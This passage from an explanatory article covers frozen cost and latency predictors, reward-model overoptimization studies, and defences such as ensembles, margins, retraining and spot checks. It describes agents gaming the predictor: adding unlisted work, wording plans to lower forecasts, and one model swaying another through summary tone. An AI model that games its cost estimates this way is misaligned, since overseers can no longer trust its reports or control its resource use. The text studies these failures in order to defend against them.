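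| Limit | BRP-NAS | New predictor | Mixed method | Share of designs measured in the mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 ms | 2.12 ms | 3.18 ms | 1.72 ms | 22% |
| 4.02 ms | 4.97 ms | 3.82 ms | 3.82 ms | 11% |
| 8.02 ms | 8.39 ms | 6.94 ms | 6.15 ms | 12% |

BRP-NAS led to a design over the limit in all three searches, and the new predictor did so in one. In that search, which evaluated nearly 10,000 designs, the selected design was 57 per cent over the limit. Yet the new predictor is very good by ordinary standards. When Sampath and colleagues averaged the rankings of ten trained copies, the result had a correlation of 0.993 with the true ranking on this processor. Accuracy across all designs is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on the one design that a long search will select.

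The mixed method stayed within every limit. Sampath and colleagues estimate that it took 12 to 22 per cent of the time needed to measure every design. Three searches are a small sample, but the result agrees with Laube and colleagues' findings.

### When more search makes things worse

In the example with 1,000 equal plans, searching longer makes the chosen plan neither better nor worse. Research on reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answer, shows that searching longer can lead to worse choices.

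Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. One method was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. As n grew, the predicted score kept rising, but the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell.

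For best-of-n, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. (These are unrelated to the α and β in earlier formulas.) The true score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, held up better.

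They attribute the two parts of the curve to different causes. Random error in the predictions makes the true score rise more slowly than the predicted score. This is the selection effect again, and their formula for it is the Bayesian correction given above. If it were the only problem, choosing a higher predicted score would still raise the true score on average. The eventual decline probably comes from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps.

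A cost predictor could fail in the same way. If every plan in its training data that made few calls to outside services was inexpensive, it may give a very low forecast to a plan whose single call starts a month of computing. A long search is more likely than a short one to find such a plan, and the actual cost would then rise as the forecast fell. Gao and colleagues did not study deliberate manipulation because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

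A more recent study examines how much search a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of K and log M)

where K is the amount of optimisation, equal to d² in the notation above, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M by much, more search adds nothing and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons.

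Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 answers to each question and recorded the highest true score. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a linear function of M explained only 57 per cent.

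Either way, more data gives little protection. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent. These numbers won't apply to effort, because a measured cost contains more information than a judgement that one answer is better than another. But more data probably gives little protection there too, which is a reason for designers to limit how many plans the agent compares, based on how many measured costs the predictor has learned from.

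### What the predictor does not see

A frozen predictor also goes out of date. Sampath and colleagues note that each update to the hardware, or to the software that prepares a network for it, can make a latency predictor unreliable. An agent in training changes much more than a processor does. If training teaches the coding agent from the earlier example, which re-reads its history at every step, to explore for 40 steps instead of 20, a predictor frozen beforehand will predict less than a third of its input tokens. If the agent instead becomes more efficient, the predictions will be too high, and the penalty will discourage plans that now use few tokens.

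Training may push the agent to use more effort, because the score no longer depends on the effort it actually uses. Suppose a job is worth 12 points, the predictor forecasts 10 units of effort from the agent's plan, and the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Adding 5 units of checking that the plan does not mention could raise the success rate to 95 per cent. The expected value would rise by 0.6 points and the penalty would stay the same, so reinforcement learning favours the extra checking. With λ at 1, a penalty on actual effort would have risen by 5 points. Once the agent does this checking, the forecast is too low, even though the frozen predictor has not changed.

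The predictor also needs a description of each plan to tell plans apart, and the agent will often have written it. "Run the tests and fix what fails" may get a lower forecast than a list of forty steps describing the same work. An agent that words a plan to lower the forecast is tampering with the predictor's input. Reinforcement learning can produce the same wording without the agent having that aim. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, a model learned to influence a fixed second model through the tone of its summaries.

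Designers could let the predictor read only the user's original task description, which the agent could not alter to lower the forecast. But every plan for the task would then get the same forecast, so the penalty could not favour a low-effort plan over a high-effort one. It could only help decide whether to attempt the task. A better compromise is to have the agent submit its plan as a list of permitted actions with limits on each, and to block anything not on the list. The agent could then lower the forecast by omitting work only if it actually skipped that work. It would lose some freedom to adapt when the plan goes wrong.

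A separate predictor also lacks the agent's private information about its plans for the work, but the results of Ouyang and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the loss is small for current systems.

### Ensembles, margins, retraining and spot checks

Averaging several predictors reduces the selection effect if their errors differ. In the running example, averaging four predictors with independent errors cuts the standard deviation from 20 to 10 and raises the average of the lowest of 1,000 forecasts from 35 to 68. But predictors trained on the same records tend to share mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the lowest forecast averages only about 49. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

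Another reply is to add a margin for uncertainty to each forecast, giving a cautious upper estimate. The margin has to grow with the number of plans, to 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 plans and 4.86 for a million. A margin of two standard deviations, which seems generous for a single plan, adds 40 units in the example and raises the lowest of 1,000 forecasts from 35 to 75, still 25 units too low. Adding the same margin to every plan also leaves their order by predicted cost unchanged.

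Margins that vary with the predictor's uncertainty are more useful, but a predictor can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. Sampath and colleagues counted the designs that were predicted to meet a latency limit but actually exceeded it, and found 256 on average across a range of limits. Excluding all designs with very uncertain predictions still left 225, so the uncertainty estimates caught only about one in eight. The mixed search did better because it measured the uncertain designs, which corrected the predictions and kept good designs under consideration.

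Scheduled retraining updates a predictor that has gone out of date. It also helps when the search has moved to unfamiliar plans, because the new data will include some of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed repeated retraining of a reward model and concluded that k rounds should increase the final true score by an amount proportional to log k, but would not reduce the part of the problem caused by random error.

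Suppose, for example, that the designers measure the chosen plan after each search of the 1,000 equal plans and correct its forecast to 100, and that this teaches the predictor nothing about the other plans. The next search finds the plan with the second-lowest forecast, which averages about 41. After ten rounds, the lowest remaining forecast is still only about 54. Retraining on the agent's own runs would also let the agent influence the records again, so the designers should choose the jobs themselves.

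They should also test a new predictor on separate groups of plans before freezing it, since its average accuracy over all plans is not enough. *ESM* (2025), a method for building latency predictors, divides network designs into groups and tests the accuracy in each. If any group falls short of a threshold, it collects more measurements and retrains the predictor. For an effort penalty, the plans with the lowest forecasts need the most thorough testing, since the agent will choose from those.

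The same applies to spot checks once the agent is at work. If the designers check 50 of the 1,000 plans at random, the forecasts and the actual costs will both average about 100, so the predictor will look accurate even though the agent is carrying out a plan with a forecast of 35 and a cost of 100. Checking the chosen plan reveals the error at once, which is why Laube and colleagues benefited so much from measuring only the selected designs.

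A latency search can measure a design before anyone relies on it, because running a small network once is quick and harmless. Designers cannot safely run such a trial on a plan that might take over a data centre. They could instead let the agent begin under a hard limit on resource use, set slightly above the forecast, and stop it when it reaches the limit. In the example, an agent with a forecast of 35 and a limit of 40 would stop with 60 units of work still to do. The job would fail, but the agent would have used 40 units on the mistaken forecast instead of 100.
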